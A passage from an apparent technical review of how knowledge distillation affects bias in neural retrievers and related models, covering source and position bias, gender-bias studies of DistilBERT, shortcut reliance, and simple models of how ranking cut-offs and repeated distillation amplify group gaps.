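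Their most direct evidence comes from rewriting documents at different sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are, and is separate from the temperature used in distillation. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text with nearly the same meaning, and the retriever ANCE scored it higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections. A language model wrote every text in this test, so a difference between human and machine authors can't explain the result. But temperature may also have changed other features of the text, such as how unusual the words were.

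They then estimated the effect of perplexity by regression, for six retrievers on three collections. Ten of the 18 estimates were significantly negative, but only one of the six on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, was. The method has a weakness that matters more than the count. It uses only the variation in perplexity that comes from who wrote the document, so with two kinds of author the estimate comes down to a simple ratio:

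effect = (average score of machine text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of machine text − average perplexity of human text)

Machine text has lower perplexity, so the difference in perplexity in the denominator is negative. If a retriever scores machine text higher for any reason, the difference in scores in the numerator is positive and the estimate is negative. The regression would therefore show an effect of perplexity even if the retriever were responding to length or vocabulary. The estimate is right only if authorship affects the score through perplexity alone, which is the point in dispute.

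Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation on individual pairs of passages. They attached the word-predicting part of BERT to each retriever, computed the perplexity of both versions of a passage, and checked whether the retriever scored the more predictable one higher. It did so about half the time, as it would by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after. However, retrieval training changes a model's internal representations, so the attached part may not have measured perplexity accurately.

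Before it was trained on any labels, Contriever preferred human text, even though the machine-written versions already had lower perplexity. This is harder to reconcile with a built-in preference for predictable text, because Contriever also starts from a language model.

Huang and colleagues found that passages people labelled relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will score machine-written text higher, even if its training data contained none. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.02 to −0.03 for the five retrievers trained on relevance labels. Perplexity therefore explains at most about a thousandth of the variation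 in scores. Most of that variation comes from relevance, so a weak cue could still decide between two versions of the same passage, but the retrievers probably use other cues as well.

A test of this account changed only the negatives, the wrong documents that BERT trained against. Negatives that are relevant passages for other queries share the features of relevant passages in general, so these features do little to help BERT tell the two apart. Hard negatives come from the whole collection, so they still differ from relevant passages in these features.

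| Wrong documents in training | Average source preference |
|---|---|
| Other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 |
| Those plus one hard negative | −0.097 |
| One hard negative only | −0.109 |

The account predicts this order, which was the same for three random seeds. But hard negatives are also more difficult, and the retriever trained without them was less accurate, so the passages' features may not be the only cause. Distilled retrievers usually train on hard negatives too.

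### Short documents, exact names and repetition

The evidence is weaker for other surface preferences, because researchers have mostly measured them in finished retrievers. Fayyaz and colleagues built pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles in which people had marked individual facts. They wrote a query for each fact, such as who published a certain video game. For each feature they compared a retriever's scores on 250 pairs that differed only in that feature, and summarised the result as

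t = average difference in score / standard error of that average

With 250 pairs, a t above 1.97 is statistically significant. A t of 14.3 means that the average difference is about 0.9 standard deviations.

The test for exact matching used people and places that have both a short and a long name, such as "US" and "United States". The query used one of the names. In each pair of documents, one document used the same name as the query and the other used the alternative.

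| Retriever | t, short name in query | t, long name in query |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever, no relevance labels | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Dragon+ | 16.6 | 21.0 |

All the differences favour the document that repeats the query's wording. Contriever had nearly all of this preference before it was trained on any relevance labels, so MS MARCO can't be the main source. Contriever may have learned it from unlabelled text, where two passages from the same article usually share the same names.

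Fayyaz and colleagues tested for length bias by comparing a single sentence containing the answer with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. The retrievers scored the single sentence higher. The researchers suggest that this comes from the design of bi-encoders, which have to fit a whole document into one embedding, so every unrelated sentence dilutes the relevant one. If they are right, balancing the lengths in the training data would help less than balancing positions did.

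Repeating the name from the query also raised a document's score, but by less than length, exact name matches and position did. Training on labels clearly helped. The version of Contriever trained without labels tended to score a document without the answer above one that had it, while the Dragon retrievers, which had more supervision, were the best at scoring documents with the answer higher.

These preferences have a larger effect when combined. In the hardest test, a decoy document repeated the name from the query twice, then mentioned it in a sentence that didn't give the answer. The competing document had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Dragon+ scored the right document higher in 1.2% of pairs, and both versions of Contriever did so in less than 1%. ColBERT, the type of model that was one of TAS-B's two teachers, did so in only 7.6%, so a teacher can have some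 of the same surface preferences as its student.

### What a teacher might change

A cross-encoder teacher might reduce position bias. Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which bi-encoders and ColBERT-style models did worse when the answer came late in the text, while cross-encoders were hardly affected. Yu and colleagues therefore trusted cross-encoders to check their questions.

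Suppose document A has the answer in its first sentence, B has it in its last, C doesn't have it, and only A is labeled relevant. Contrastive training uses target probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, so it treats B as no better than C. A cross-encoder that ignores position might score the three documents 3, 3 and 0, which a softmax converts to probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. To match these, a student must score B as high as A. This only works if the candidate sets contain documents like B. If every good document has its answer at the start, even a position-neutral teacher's scores provide no training signal for finding answers later in the text.

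Cross-encoders can learn this bias too. Hofstätter and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that rerankers trained on mostly early answers inherit the skew. A teacher can also favour openings without information about their position. The three cross-encoders that checked the questions scored each part of an article separately, without information about its position, yet 70% of the questions that passed were about the beginning. Openings of Wikipedia articles usually name and define their subject, which probably makes questions about them easier to match. A developer who used a cross-encoder's margins to choose training examples would get a set skewed towards early answers and might pass that skew on to the student.

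Dai and colleagues found that neural rerankers, which often serve as teachers, show even stronger source bias than retrievers do, favouring machine-written text. The same cross-encoder could therefore make a student less sensitive to position but more inclined towards machine-written text.

Among the finished retrievers that Huang and colleagues tested, TAS-B, which learned from teachers' scores, had an average source preference of −0.115 over the 14 sets of queries. ANCE, which learned from labels, had −0.106. Retrievers can evidently develop the preference without a teacher, but these two also differ in their starting models and training methods, so the small gap between them is not reliable evidence about the effect of distillation.

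No one seems to have tested either possibility directly, though a test for position would take little computing. Yu and colleagues published their training sets, and all 32 of their runs together took about 48 hours on a single data-centre graphics card. Someone could have a cross-encoder score the same documents, train the same eight models to match its scores, and compare the position sensitivity index with the values above. Repeating this with a second cross-encoder, trained only on early answers, would show how much of a teacher's position bias the students acquire.

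## Do distilled models end up more biased than their teachers?

No published study appears to have measured a social bias in a retriever before and after it learned from a teacher's attention or relevance scores. The closest experiments used recommender systems, and the rest used language models and image classifiers. Their results conflict, sometimes for the same teacher and student.

### Recommenders and unpopular items

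*Unbiased Knowledge Distillation for Recommendation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that work much like a bi-encoder. Each user and each item has an embedding, and the system ranks items for a user by the dot product of the two embeddings. The teacher's embeddings had 100 dimensions and the student's had 10.

The researchers tried four distillation methods on three datasets. They measured recall, the share of the items a user liked that appeared in the top ten, separately for popular and unpopular items. The table gives the results for unpopular items.

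| Model | Films | Apps | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Undistilled student | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Distilled students | 0.011–0.024 | 0.006–0.010 | 0.007–0.009 |

All twelve distilled students found fewer unpopular items than the undistilled student, by about 22% on average, and more of the popular ones. For films, the teacher's recall was 5 times as high for popular items as for unpopular ones. The ratio was 8.6 for the undistilled student and between 9.2 and 20 for the distilled students. Distillation therefore amplified the bias relative to both the teacher and the undistilled student, even though the teacher was the less biased of the two.

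Chen and colleagues trace this to how the methods use the teacher's ranking. The methods treat the teacher's top items as correct answers and give them extra weight, so popular items dominate the student's training.

Their remedy sorts items into groups of similar popularity and trains the student to copy the teacher's ranking only within each group, so the student isn't trained to rank a blockbuster above an obscure film. With this method, recall of unpopular items was higher than the undistilled student's on all three datasets (0.031, 0.015 and 0.021), and overall recall was higher than with any of the other distillation methods. Reducing the teacher's popularity bias before distillation helped less.

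Popularity is not a social bias, and the effect might also be weaker in retrievers than in these recommenders. The recommenders learn about an item only from the people who used it, so they have little information about unpopular items. A retriever processes the text, so what it learns from one biography can help it rank another.

### DistilBERT and gender associations

Much of the debate about social bias concerns DistilBERT, the smaller version of BERT that several retrievers build on. *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured DistilBERT's gender associations with the Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT).

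SEAT puts words into bland sentences such as "This is a …" and compares the embeddings of the sentences. Suppose A is a set of career words and B a set of family words. For each gendered word w, the test computes

s(w) = average cosine similarity of w with A − average cosine similarity of w with B

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length one. The SEAT score is then

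d = (average s of male words − average s of female words) / standard deviation of s over all these words

If male words average 0.05, female words average −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.06, the score is 1. A score of zero means male and female words are equally close to careers. Ahn and colleagues ran six such tests. They compared careers with family, maths with arts, and science with arts, each once using names and once using words like "he" and "she".

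Versions of DistilBERT with fewer layers had higher scores, with a correlation of −0.82 between number of layers and score, so the student's size seems to matter.

They then examined the training loss. DistilBERT learns simultaneously to predict missing words, match the teacher's probabilities for those words, and match the direction of the teacher's embeddings. The researchers left out each of the two teacher-matching losses in turn. GLUE is a collection of language tasks used to measure general ability.

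| Training | Average SEAT score | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.992 | 76.7 |
| Without matching the teacher's embeddings | 0.960 | 76.3 |
| Without matching the teacher's probabilities | 0.670 | 75.2 |

This suggests that copying the teacher's probabilities increases the bias, but the averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The six scores behind the 0.670 actually average 0.697, and they didn't all fall. The score for maths fell from 1.428 to 0.139 with names but rose from 0.907 to 1.153 with pronouns. Most of the overall drop comes from the name tests for maths and science.

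The experiment also lacks two baselines it needs. The last model in the table isn't an undistilled student, because it still learned from the teacher's embeddings, and the paper's tables don't include a SEAT score for BERT itself. Ahn and colleagues rely on earlier work by Silva and colleagues for the claim that distillation makes a model more biased than its teacher.

Their remedy blends gendered words during distillation. When a word from a list of ten pairs appears, such as "he" and "she", the student receives a random mixture of the two words' embeddings:

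x̄ = λx_male + (1 − λ)x_female

The student's target is the same mixture of the teacher's outputs for the two words. This lowered the average SEAT score from 0.992 to 0.738 and left the average GLUE score at 76.7. Distilling from a teacher already treated with a debiasing method gave an average SEAT score of 0.836.

Nearly all of the improvement was in the pronoun tests, whose average fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The average for names fell only from 1.34 to 1.20. The list contained just one pair of names, Mary and John, so the method probably helps mainly with the words it blends.

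### When the same model looks fairer

Other studies of DistilBERT reached the opposite conclusion. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) cites a report by Delobelle and Berendt that distilling language models can reduce bias, and its own results at first seem to confirm this.

They had models fill in a missing word in 2,506 sentences. In 1,522 of these, nothing indicated the person's gender, so a fair model should give male and female words similar probabilities. In the other 984, the context made the gender clear, so a good model should give words of that gender a much higher probability. For each sentence, they took the difference between the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word.

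On the neutral sentences, DistilBERT scored about 20% better than BERT, and the distilled version of RoBERTa, a similar model, scored about 30% better than the original. On the sentences with a clear gender, both distilled models scored more than 25% worse. They were less certain than their teachers about gender, even where the sentence stated it.

Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that the distilled models were simply worse at filling in words. In sentences with a clear gender, BERT's first guess was a gendered word 80% of the time, compared with 58% for DistilBERT, whether or not the gender was right. Giving gendered words lower probabilities could make a model look fairer. Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, while DistilBERT gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The difference halves from 0.4 to 0.2, but both models still rate "he" three times as likely as "she".

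This kind of improvement would not help in search. If a student's scores are all half its teacher's, the passage about a man still ranks above the equally good one about a woman.

*An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (Leteno, Gourru and colleagues, 2024) found the two models about equally accurate, so lost ability can't explain its results. The models predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography. For each occupation, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of men and women that each model recognised correctly. If a model recognised 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap would be 0.2.

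DistilBERT and BERT had similar gaps for most occupations. In those with the most uneven gender ratios, DistilBERT was as fair as BERT or fairer. The fine-tuning data affected the gap much more than distillation did. The average gap was 0.42 when the biographies kept their original gender imbalance and 0.13 when each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

Leteno and colleagues also switched off each of the 12 attention heads in turn. In BERT, the size of the gap depended heavily on which head was off, especially for rare occupations with few men or few women. The gap varied less in DistilBERT, so the bias was spread more evenly across the heads. The heads that most affected the gap also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the model again.

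This seems to conflict with the finding that the same few heads carry gender information in several retrievers. However, Leteno and colleagues switched off the same-numbered head in every layer at once, so their test could not isolate individual heads in the last layers. If bias is spread across a reader's heads, leaving one head out of the average would remove little of it from the attention scores that a retriever copies.

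### Small groups and shortcuts

Distillation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a ten-point drop in its accuracy lowers the average by only 0.2 points.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found in *Teacher's pet* that distillation can reduce accuracy on some groups, such as classes with few training examples. They compared distilled students with the same students trained on ordinary labels, so the difference in size between teacher and student can't account for the result. They traced the losses to the teacher's errors, which the students copied and amplified.

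Their remedy reduces the teacher's influence on groups for which it is less reliable. On several image benchmarks, this kept the gain in overall accuracy and improved accuracy on the small groups. A developer could do something similar with a retriever, but would first have to find out which groups the teacher scores unreliably. *Robust distillation for worst-class performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such corrections should be made when training the teacher or the student.

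Cheng and colleagues studied shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. In one of their image collections, most landbirds appear against a land background, so a model can often identify the bird from the background alone. They measured reliance on shortcuts by the spurious gap:

spurious gap = performance on ordinary test data − performance on examples where the shortcut fails

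A model that scores 95% on ordinary pictures and 70% on landbirds over water has a spurious gap of 25 points.

The experiments compared each distilled student with its teacher and with a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. They covered text and image models of several sizes, using ordinary training and eight methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Each experiment was run with three random seeds.

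They also tested three ways to improve distillation: training the teacher and the student on data with fewer shortcuts, distilling from a large model in steps, each to a slightly smaller model, and starting the student from a copy of some of the teacher's layers. The table shows the average difference in spurious gap for each comparison, in points.

| Distillation | Teacher and student | Undistilled and distilled student |
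|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| With better data | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| In steps | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Starting from the teacher's layers | 11.5 | 2.0 |

The students generally relied more on shortcuts than their teachers, and all three remedies narrowed the difference. However, the sizes of the differences in the first column are doubtful. Teacher and student differed on average by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 points on the harder examples, so their spurious gaps can differ by at most the sum, 12.4 points, unless the averages cover different tests. If the student's scores were lower than the teacher's by exactly these amounts, its spurious gap would be only 2.2 points larger. The ranking of the remedies is more trustworthy because the differences on the harder examples give the same ranking.

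In the second column, distilled students have a larger spurious gap than undistilled ones because they did better on ordinary data and about the same on the harder examples. Suppose an undistilled student scores 80% on ordinary data and 60% on the harder examples, and a distilled one scores 82% and 60%. The gap grows from 20 to 22 points, but the distilled student is no worse on the harder examples. In a retriever, a change like this would widen the difference between groups without making the results worse for either.

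Larger teachers did not reliably help. In one case, switching to a larger teacher raised the smallest student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1. Students closest in size to their teachers copied them best.

These students copied outputs, so we can infer little about attention distillation from the results. Cheng and colleagues did compare the internal representations of teachers and students. These matched well at each layer on ordinary data, but diverged in the middle and later layers on the harder examples. If this also happens in retrievers, a student could match its teacher closely on typical queries and still behave differently on unusual ones.

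### Recent language models

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence about social bias in distilled language models. The study used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Half of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". For example, a question might mention a young man and an old man and ask which is bad with computers.

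Rath trained small models on about 52,000 general instructions, paired either with a larger model's answers or with human-written ones. Any difference between the two versions must come from the training answers or from chance. Rath then measured how often the trained model picked the stereotype on questions it had answered "unknown" before this training.

Even the untrained model sometimes switches from "unknown" to the stereotype when asked again, because it samples its answers at random. Rath measured this rate and subtracted it, so zero in the last two columns below means no more switching than random sampling produces. The ranges cover three training runs, except for Phi, which had only one run of each kind.

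| Student | Switching by chance | Human-written answers | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 points | 5.8 to 8.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.4% | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 points | −2.5 to 1.4 points |
| OLMo-2-1B | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 points | 9.7 to 15.7 points |

In the first three models, learning from a teacher led to a few points more stereotyping than learning from people. OLMo's own answers were too unstable for a firm conclusion.

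Most of the new stereotypes did not come from the teacher. In a separate set of ten distilled students, when a student newly chose a stereotype, the teacher had given the same answer in 5–44% of cases and had answered "unknown" in 50–95%. The training instructions almost never led the teacher to decline, so the students had little chance to learn when to decline. A fair teacher can't pass on behaviour that the training examples don't elicit, and a retriever's candidate sets similarly limit what it can learn.

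Rath also trained some students to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which is closer to score distillation than copying finished answers is. Compared with training on human-written answers, this method reduced excess switching from 3.0 to 0.4 points for Gemma but increased it from 11.0 to 19.7 for OLMo and from 4.5 to 11.0 for a very small SmolLM2 model. Excess switching barely changed for another small model.

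A conventional bias score can be very misleading for these students. After distillation, one version of SmolLM2-1.7B gave stereotyped answers to 22% of the unanswerable questions, down from 50%. It had mostly learned to choose "unknown", which it did on 59% of these questions, up from 5%. It also chose "unknown" when the text contained the answer, and its accuracy on a set of such questions fell from 55% to 36%.

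Teaching students to decline to answer had a similar drawback. When at least 1% of the training data was questions answered "unknown", the students chose "Cannot be determined" on 63–95% of science questions that had a correct answer, compared with 14% for the untrained model. Adding only 0.5%, and pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable version, preserved more of the original "unknown" answers but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points.

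The results also depend on the multiple-choice format. When SmolLM2 students answered in their own words, distillation changed the share of stereotypes among answers that named one person by at most two percentage points. A retriever cannot decline to choose, because it must rank one passage above another. Rath's free-text results may therefore be the better guide to search, though neither test involves ranking.

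Other recent work covers different failures. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text inherit their teacher's biases and failure modes. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn that a student can predict text about as well as its teacher but be less truthful. They repaired GPT-2 students after distillation, using pairs of good and bad answers and none of the original training data. The repair improved the students' scores on truthfulness and ethical judgement by 1.6–8.6% and raised perplexity by at most 1.6%. The researchers did not test for social bias.

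### Why the studies disagree

DistilBERT looks more neutral than its teacher, BERT, on the word-filling test and about equally fair on the biography test, but the earlier work behind the study by Ahn and colleagues found more bias after distillation. The teacher and student are the same in each case, so the student's size can't explain these differences. The measure and the task must account for much of the disagreement.

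Which measure matters depends on how developers use the model. Rath cites Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' finding that bias measured inside a model does not correlate with bias in its applications. A retriever may be a partial exception, because it ranks documents by embedding similarity, which is close to what SEAT measures. But Ahn and colleagues tested DistilBERT before any retrieval training, which could change those similarities.

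The baseline also makes a large difference, as these studies show.

| Study | Student compared with teacher | Distilled compared with undistilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, unpopular items | Much more biased | More biased |
| Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, toxic posts | Much less fair | Slightly fairer |
| Cheng and colleagues, shortcuts | More reliant | Slightly more reliant |
| Leteno and colleagues, occupations | About equally fair | Not tested |

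Comparing a student with its teacher usually shows a larger effect than distillation alone has, because the comparison also includes the effect of the student's size, as in the toxic-post experiment. The effect of distillation alone depends on the training settings. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also found that students trained at higher temperatures treated similar inputs more consistently.

A distilled retriever may well be more biased than its teacher, then, partly because it is smaller. It is harder to predict whether it would be more biased than an undistilled retriever of the same size. The recommender experiments suggest it could be if training gives extra weight to the items the teacher ranks highest. Training a retriever on pseudo-labels is an extreme case of this weighting, because they count only the teacher's top document as right.

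## Why would copying a biased score make the bias larger?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same bias as the teacher. For the bias to grow, either the copy has to be imperfect or search has to magnify the bias afterwards. Simple calculations with invented numbers can illustrate how this could happen, but nobody seems to have measured the corresponding quantities in a retriever.

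### A perfect copy

Suppose a teacher scores every passage as

T = r + b·g

where r is the passage's relevance, g is 1 for passages about men and 0 for passages about women, and b is a bonus. With b = 0.1, a passage about a man scores 0.1 higher than an equally relevant one about a woman. A student that matches every score exactly has the same bonus, so it inherits the bias without amplifying it.

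Adding correct labels to training weakens the bonus but doesn't remove it. *PCoreSet* (2025), which studies classifiers that learn from vision-language models, shows that if the correct label has weight λ in the training target, the teacher's prediction keeps weight 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5 and unbiased labels, half of the bonus would remain.

Minimizing the KL divergence is less strict than matching scores exactly, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores within a candidate set. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 2.1 and 1.1. If every passage in a set is about a man, the bonus cancels out and the student learns nothing about it. Izacard and Grave compute the shares separately for each question, and the passages retrieved for a question about one person will mostly be about that person. Only sets that contain both groups can correct the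 student's gender preference, so a student could match its teacher on many single-gender sets and still have a larger or smaller preference than the teacher when it searches the whole collection.

### A student that cannot judge relevance well

A bi-encoder can't estimate relevance as well as a cross-encoder, but it can easily detect words like "he" and "she". *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) argues, for a simplified classifier, that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. If the student can represent gender but not much of what makes a document relevant, it may use gender as a substitute for relevance.

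To see how, let relevance in the training data be

r = c·g + u

where c is how much more relevant the passages about men are on average, and u is the variation that has nothing to do with gender. The student can detect g but sees only a noisy signal of relevance, z = r + e. The error e and the variation u are independent of gender and of each other.

The average signal is c higher for passages about men. When a passage's signal is above its group's average, part of the excess is real and part is error. The real part is, on average, a share

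L = var(u) / (var(u) + var(e))

The student's best guess of the relevance is therefore c·g + L(z − c·g). Adding the teacher's bonus gives the linear score with the smallest squared error:

student's score = L·z + (b + c(1 − L))·g

With b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and L = 0.5, this is 0.5z + 0.2g. Two equally relevant passages differ by 0.2 on average, twice the teacher's bonus. The weight on the relevance signal has also halved, so a passage about a woman needs a signal 0.4 higher to get an equal score, whereas an advantage of 0.1 in relevance was enough with the teacher.

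The table shows other cases, all with b = 0.1.

| c | L | Student's group term | Extra relevance signal needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, passages about men are less relevant on average in the training data. The student also learns this pattern, which exactly cancels the teacher's bonus. With c = −0.3, the student would favour passages about women. The same student and teacher could therefore show more bias on one dataset and less on another, which fits the mixed results from distilled models.

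An audit could easily miss the change because both the teacher and the student score passages about men b + c = 0.3 higher on average than passages about women. Only a comparison of equally relevant passages, such as the paired documents in Grep-BiasIR, would show that the bonus had doubled.

### The same problem in hiring and lending

Economists worked out this algebra long before retriever distillation. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, considered an employer who pays workers according to an unreliable test score and the average ability of their group. The less reliable the test, the more weight the employer puts on the group average. If two workers are equally able, the one from the group with the lower average is therefore paid less.

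Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay still matched its average productivity. The student retriever could be defended in the same way, since its group term makes its scores more accurate on the training data, but c may be wrong for later queries. Even where c is right on average, it lowers the score of a highly relevant passage about a woman because other passages about women were less relevant.

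This can happen even if the teacher is fair. With b = 0, c = 0.2 and L = 0.5, the student still has a group term of 0.1. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a related result about simplified scoring rules. In their example, a college stops reading application essays. If disadvantaged applicants have fewer strong essays on average, their background helps predict the quality of the unread essays. A college that only wants accurate predictions then has a reason to count that background against them, which it didn't have when it read the essays. The proof covers rules that sort applicants into cells and give everyone in a cell the same score, so it applies to neural retrievers only by analogy.

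Hiding the group from the student may not help either. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) used US survey data to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities every month, based only on their assets, debt and income. Among people who did pay, those with at most a high-school degree were still less likely to be classed as creditworthy than those with more education. The financial variables carried information about education. In a retriever, occupations and topics could likewise carry information about gender, even after every "he" and "she" had been removed.

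### Amplification without a smaller student

A student the same size as its teacher can also exaggerate the teacher's bias. Lukasik and colleagues distilled an image classifier into another of the same design. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest classes by 2.6 points. They link this drop to cases in which the teacher is confident and wrong. A teacher that assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 pushes the student towards that answer much more strongly than an undecided teacher does.

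A similar pattern appeared for social groups in census data, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. But distillation doesn't always hurt the weakest group. On one image collection with very uneven class sizes, it raised accuracy on the hardest class by 4.4 points.

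The training procedure itself may contribute. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) reports that students tended to exaggerate their teachers' confidence in more than 20 image and language settings, even when both had the same design. Stretching all the scores equally would not change a ranking, but the paper also describes how gradient descent, the usual training method, learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones, which could change it. In the paper's linear model, the share of a pattern learned by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the pattern's strength, and the student's share is multiplied by the teacher's.

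Suppose the teacher stops training after learning 95% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student that trains for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns 95% of 95%, or about 90%, of the strong pattern and 50% of 50%, or 25%, of the weak one. The teacher learned the strong pattern 1.9 times as well as the weak one, and the student learns it 3.6 times as well. If gender were a strong pattern and the finer points of relevance a weak one, the student would rely relatively more on gender than the teacher does.

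It is unknown whether gender is such a pattern in a retriever. The effect also disappears if the student trains long enough, although Nagarajan and colleagues say that distillation typically stops early. The exaggeration can be useful because weak patterns are often noise. Nagarajan and colleagues give this as the reason students sometimes outperform their teachers.

Theory doesn't always predict that bias will grow. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied linear models trained without a teacher and defined bias as the difference in test error between two groups. They divided the bias of a single model trained on both groups by the bias found when each group has its own model, and counted a ratio above 1 as amplification. For example, if the single model's errors differ by 0.04 and the separate models' errors differ by 0.02, the ratio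 is 2. The ratio was above or below 1 depending on the number of parameters and features relative to the amount of data. Stopping training at the right time could also prevent amplification, so a result from one student may not hold for the same student with other settings.

### What a cut-off does to a small gap

A search engine shows only the highest-scoring passages, and a small gap between groups matters more among the top scores than in the middle of the range. For example, two groups of equal size might have normally distributed scores whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the threshold is at the lower group's average, the favoured group gets 54% of the places. It gets about 63% if only 1% of the lower group passes, and 66% if only 0.1% does.

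This adds to the effect of a limited student. If the relevance scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, and b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and L = 0.5 as before, the average gap is 0.3 for both teacher and student. But the student's scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.06 within each group, so the same gap is larger relative to the spread. In each row of the table, 1% of the passages about women pass the threshold.

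| Ranking by | Gap in standard deviations | Share of places for passages about men |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | 0.13 | 59% |
| Teacher's score | 0.20 | 63% |
| Student's score | 0.28 | 67% |

The student's results lean further towards men than the teacher's, although the difference between the groups' average scores hasn't changed.

A cut-off can create a skew even when neither group gets a bonus or has higher average relevance. Aigner and Cain describe a labour market in which the test is less reliable for one group and employers hire only people with high predicted ability. Members of that group rarely qualify because their predictions stay close to the average. The same could happen if passages about women gave the student less information, for instance because they were shorter. If relevance has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but L is 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women, then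 with a threshold of 2, passages about men get about 68% of the places.

This assumes that the student corrects for the difference in reliability. If it used the noisy signals without correction, scores would vary more for the passages it models less well, and more of those passages would rank at the top by chance.

### Repeating the process

Attention distillation can run for several rounds, and each new retriever selects the passages that train the next reader. Suppose passages about men start as 60% of those retrieved, which is odds of 60:40, or 1.5. If each round multiplied the odds by 1.2, they would rise to 1.8, 2.16 and 2.59 over three rounds, and the share would rise to 64%, 68% and 72%.

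The factor of 1.2 is a guess. Izacard and Grave report the accuracy of each round but no measure of bias, so the true factor could be 1 or less. With a factor of 0.9, the share would fall to 52% after three rounds.

Training the reader on questions with recorded answers could limit how much the bias grows, because those answers don't depend on which passages the retriever ranks highly. If the question is who won the 1983 Nobel Prize in medicine, the reader has to learn to use a passage about Barbara McClintock. Training the retriever to match the reader's attention then raises that passage's rank. This works only while the retriever still fetches such a passage. It also does little for questions like "Who is a famous scientist?", where many answers are right and the recorded one may itself reflect the bias.

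Restarting the reader from its original weights should also help, because it erases what the reader learned from earlier, more skewed passages. But in the runs that began with DPR's passages, Izacard and Grave carried the reader's weights over from round to round.

The factor might also shrink over time. When the loop began with keyword search on NaturalQuestions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 41.2% to 46.8% and then 47.9%, before falling to 46.2%. If the growth in bias levelled off in a similar way, with factors of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05, the share of places would reach 68% instead of 72%.

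A bias could also build up along a chain of models, such as the one in which TAS-B learned from ColBERT, which had learned from cross-encoders. But more steps don't necessarily add bias, since distilling in steps reduced the reliance on shortcuts in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### Using the teacher to correct errors

If copying a teacher's scores passes on its errors, a student might do better to use the teacher in another way. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose having the teacher estimate the student's errors instead of supplying the scores to copy. They assume that some examples have labels and that the student will have to make predictions for other, unlabelled examples. Their method repeats four steps:

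1. Compute the student's errors, or residuals, on the labelled examples.
2. Train the teacher to predict these errors.
3. Have the teacher estimate the student's errors on the unlabelled examples.
4. Subtract a fraction of the estimated errors from the student's predictions, and refit the student to the result.

If a teacher always predicts half of the true value, it predicts 5 when the true value is 10, and a student trained to match it also learns to predict 5. More training data won't help, because the target is wrong.

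With the new method, suppose the student starts at 0 and the correct value is 10. The teacher estimates that the student is 5 too low, so the student moves to 5. The student is now 5 too low, but the teacher estimates 2.5, so the student moves to 7.5, then to 8.75, and gradually approaches 10. The teacher is as biased as before, but its mistakes shrink as the student's error shrinks.

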